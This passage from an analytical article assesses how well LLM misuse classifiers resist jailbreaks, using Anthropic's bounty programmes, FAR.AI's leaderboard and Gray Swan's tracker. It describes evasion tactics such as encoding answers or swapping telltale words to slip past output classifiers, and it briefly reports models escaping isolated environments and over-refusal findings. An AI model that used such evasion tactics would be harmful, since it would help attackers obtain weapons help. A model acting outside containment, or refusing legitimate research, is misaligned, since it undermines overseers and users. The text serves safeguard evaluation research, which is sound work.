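Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier for attackers than real life in two ways. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas somebody planning real harm would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal operation it could investigate users who kept setting them off and fix the weaknesses those users found. The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question, but rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of all outcomes.

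The winning attacks are weak evidence that the output classifier was a real obstacle. Some of the most successful participants used codes or replaced telltale words with harmless ones, and Anthropic says they used the codes to get around the output classifier. They would have had little reason to disguise the answers if nothing had been checking them.

### What each classifier contributed

Sharma and colleagues came closest to separating the effects of the classifiers when they replayed a random 10% of the prompts from the first bounty programme against different combinations of defences.

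| Defences | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (a model without safety training) | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and the input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training alone stopped few of the attacks that could have worked. Adding the input classifier made by far the largest difference, but this is weak evidence that judging requests works better than judging answers. The researchers didn't test the output classifier without the input classifier, and whichever one they added first would have had more attacks left to stop.

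In an example with 1,000 attempts, 140 succeed with safety training alone. The input classifier stops 120 of these, and the output classifier stops 15 of the remaining 20. On its own, the output classifier would have stopped those 15 and an unknown number of the 120 that the input classifier stopped.

| Share of the 120 that the output classifier would also stop | Successful attempts with the output classifier alone | Attack success rate |
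|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 12.5% |
| Half | 65 | 6.5% |
| Three-quarters | 35 | 3.5% |
| All | 5 | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the 20 attempts that got past the input classifier. If it stopped the same share of the other 120, its attack success rate would be 3.5%, somewhat worse than the input classifier's 2%. But those 20 attempts aren't typical. They might be harder for any classifier to catch, or they might combine a well-disguised request with an undisguised answer, which would make them easier for the output classifier to catch. The test therefore doesn't show which classifier is better.

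Even a row for the output classifier alone would not have settled the matter, because the 44% refusal rate is for the two classifiers together. If the input classifier caused most of those refusals, it may have done well partly because its threshold was very strict.

The prompts also came from people who were attacking both classifiers at once. An attacker facing only an output classifier could have asked for the recipe openly and put all their effort into disguising the answer. Replaying old prompts doesn't show how well that would work.

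The test does show that the output classifier reduced the remaining successful attempts by a factor of four, so it caught attacks that the other classifier missed.

### The cascade and the production system

Cunningham and colleagues later tested four systems by counting the high-risk vulnerabilities in each. They found 2 in the exchange classifier and 13 in the separate input and output classifiers, but as described earlier, this difference could easily be due to chance. The table compares the separate classifiers with the two newest systems.

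| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production system (a probe, then the probe and a classifier together) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

In more than half a million queries to the cascade, nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that worked on all eight questions. But expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with automated tools and a lot of effort. The production system, which received about a third as many queries, could also have universal jailbreaks that nobody has found.

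Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found a single high-risk vulnerability, which did not work on all eight questions. Its rate is the lowest of the four systems, but one vulnerability is very little data. The production system received 22.2% of the queries sent to it and to the separate classifiers. By the same calculation as for the exchange classifier, if the two were equally hard to break, the probability that the production system would have had at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities is

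$$(0.778)^{14} + 14 \times 0.222 \times (0.778)^{13} \approx 0.15.$$

So a result this good would occur about one time in seven without a real improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the production system's rate runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000 queries, which includes the old system's 1.9. The evidence that the production system is more robust than the cascade is even weaker. If the two were equally robust, there would be about a 50% chance that the production system had at most one of their six vulnerabilities.

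The evidence of improvement is somewhat stronger for the newer designs as a group. The exchange classifier, the cascade and the production system together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Comparing this with 13 in 695,000, the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.045. This is modest evidence, and it is weaker than the probability suggests because nobody planned the comparison in advance.

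The researchers also point out that the single attack on the production system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest attack on any of the other systems. This comparison is a poor measure of robustness because the quickest of 13 attacks will usually be quicker than a single attack, even if every attack takes equally long on average.

The campaigns also differed in other ways, and the four systems guarded three different models. For the cascade and the production system, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their marking schemes, to practise on. They raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid extra for very detailed answers, but paid less for attacks that worked on only some of the questions. The practice material should have helped attackers, but the lower pay for partial success may have reduced the count of high-risk vulnerabilities,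 since an attack that works on six of the eight questions counts as one but had become less worth reporting.

### A jailbreak for $58

Anthropic designed, ran and graded all of these programmes itself. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of several companies' models. The testers broke known jailbreak techniques into 67 building blocks, then tried 1,000 random combinations of them and 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose. They used 360 harmful requests in five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats) and dropped weak combinations early to save money. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

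| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5. Newer models weren't always more resistant. Ten of the combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological threats on the older Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

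The difference between the two pairs of models is far too large to be chance. The zeros are harder to interpret, because even if none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that work could be as high as about 0.3%. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so some 300,000 could still work. The testers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. These attacks are more expensive but work better against strong defences. Outside experts used automated tools when they broke Anthropic's cascade, so an attacker with more money than this test assumes might well get through.

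The grading may also have hidden some successes. When the testers compared their automatic graders with human labels, the graders missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If a combination worked on every biology request but the graders missed a third of its successes, it would score 67% and not count as universal. The misses may not be spread so evenly, since the graders probably recognise the most detailed answers more often. But the counts are more likely to be too low than too high, because the graders wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes.

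FAR.AI also proposes as a minimal standard that no widely known or easily found jailbreak of this kind should reliably produce usable help in these areas. A developer whose model fails this standard hasn't used defences that its competitors already run, though meeting it doesn't make a model secure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues in its subtitle that frontier AI is "only as safe as its weakest model". That seems right for misuse that any of the four models could assist with, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can spend $58 on Grok instead.

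### A small chance per attempt

Gray Swan, the security company whose automated attacker Reflection AI used to test its probe, publishes a running record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It lists the chance that a single attempt, using a jailbreak of one or several messages, gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The table shows the newest models with results as of early December 2026.

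| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These chances are small for one attempt but not for a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have a 51% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons and a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. In practice, attempts are far from independent, because people who find something that works can use it again. In one set of results covering 26 models and 5.7 million attempts, only 1,179 of 4,508 red-teamers succeeded, but together they had 157,308 successes, an average of about 133 each.

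Gray Swan's rates are thousands of times higher than the rate for Anthropic's production system, but the rates count different things, so the gap doesn't measure how much the companies' safeguards differ. Gray Swan counts every successful attempt, while Cunningham and colleagues count distinct strategies that work on most of their questions. Under their method, a strategy that succeeds a hundred times counts once.

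### Was it the model or the service that refused?

When a model refuses an outside tester's request, the tester usually can't see whether the refusal came from the model's own training, an input monitor or an output monitor.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety index on 1 December, addresses part of this problem by distinguishing refusals by the model from refusals by the API, the service through which customers reach it. Models score higher on the index for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, including any monitors, but runs open models itself without safety classifiers. This is realistic, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. But it also means that a closed model's higher score may reflect the monitors around it rather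 than the model itself.

*RefusalBench*, a study of 18 models' responses to biology research prompts, suggests that refusals through Anthropic's service came from the service itself rather than from the model's case-by-case reasoning. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through that service than elsewhere, and 99.8% of Anthropic's strict refusals had the same reason code. This evidence is indirect, and the estimate of 21 ranges from 6 to 78 after adjusting for the small number of models.

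The study also warns against treating refusal rates as a measure of safety. Grok 4.20 was best at separating prompts it should refuse from those it should answer, but ranked only seventh in refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at separating the two, and no better at recognising research with both beneficial and harmful uses.

Even knowing that the service refused doesn't show whether it judged the request or the answer. Timing can sometimes help, because only a monitor that reads the answer would cut it off partway through. The next table shows how well each test in this section can distinguish between the monitors.

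| Test | What it separates |
|---|---|
| First bounty programme and public demonstration | Nothing, because both classifiers ran together |
| Component test | The effect of the input classifier, and what the output classifier adds to it |
| Separate classifiers against the exchange classifier | Two designs, but with different guarded models and classifiers of different sizes |
| Cascade and production system | Nothing, because participants attacked each system as a whole |
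| FAR.AI and Gray Swan | One company's whole system from another's |
| Artificial Analysis and *RefusalBench* | The model from the service around it |

None of these tests measures an output monitor on its own, and only the component test measures an input monitor on its own. The developers could run the missing output-only test with little effort. Anthropic already has the prompts and classifiers, and would only need to switch off the input classifier and replay the prompts.

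### What the companies did in late 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, lists continuing monitoring alongside safeguards that block requests or answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools. It made changes after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable systems. The monitoring is therefore a precaution against the models' own behaviour as well as against misuse by customers. Monitoring most uses does not show how much misuse is detected, since a monitor can check every conversation and still miss most of the harmful ones.

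In an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

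This is compatible with FAR.AI's results, in which Claude Fable 5 withstood every combination, because FAR.AI tested a minimum standard, using attacks that took few resources and didn't adapt, while Amodei was writing about what stronger models need. A monitor that is good enough for one model can be inadequate for the next, even if its recall stays the same. If each successful attack does ten times as much harm, the monitor has to let through a tenth as many attacks to keep the expected harm the same.

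Amodei called delays like this one costly, and a company has little reason to delay its products by inventing a fault in its own safeguards. His statement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic found its classifiers inadequate for its next models. It doesn't show whether they failed on requests, answers or both.
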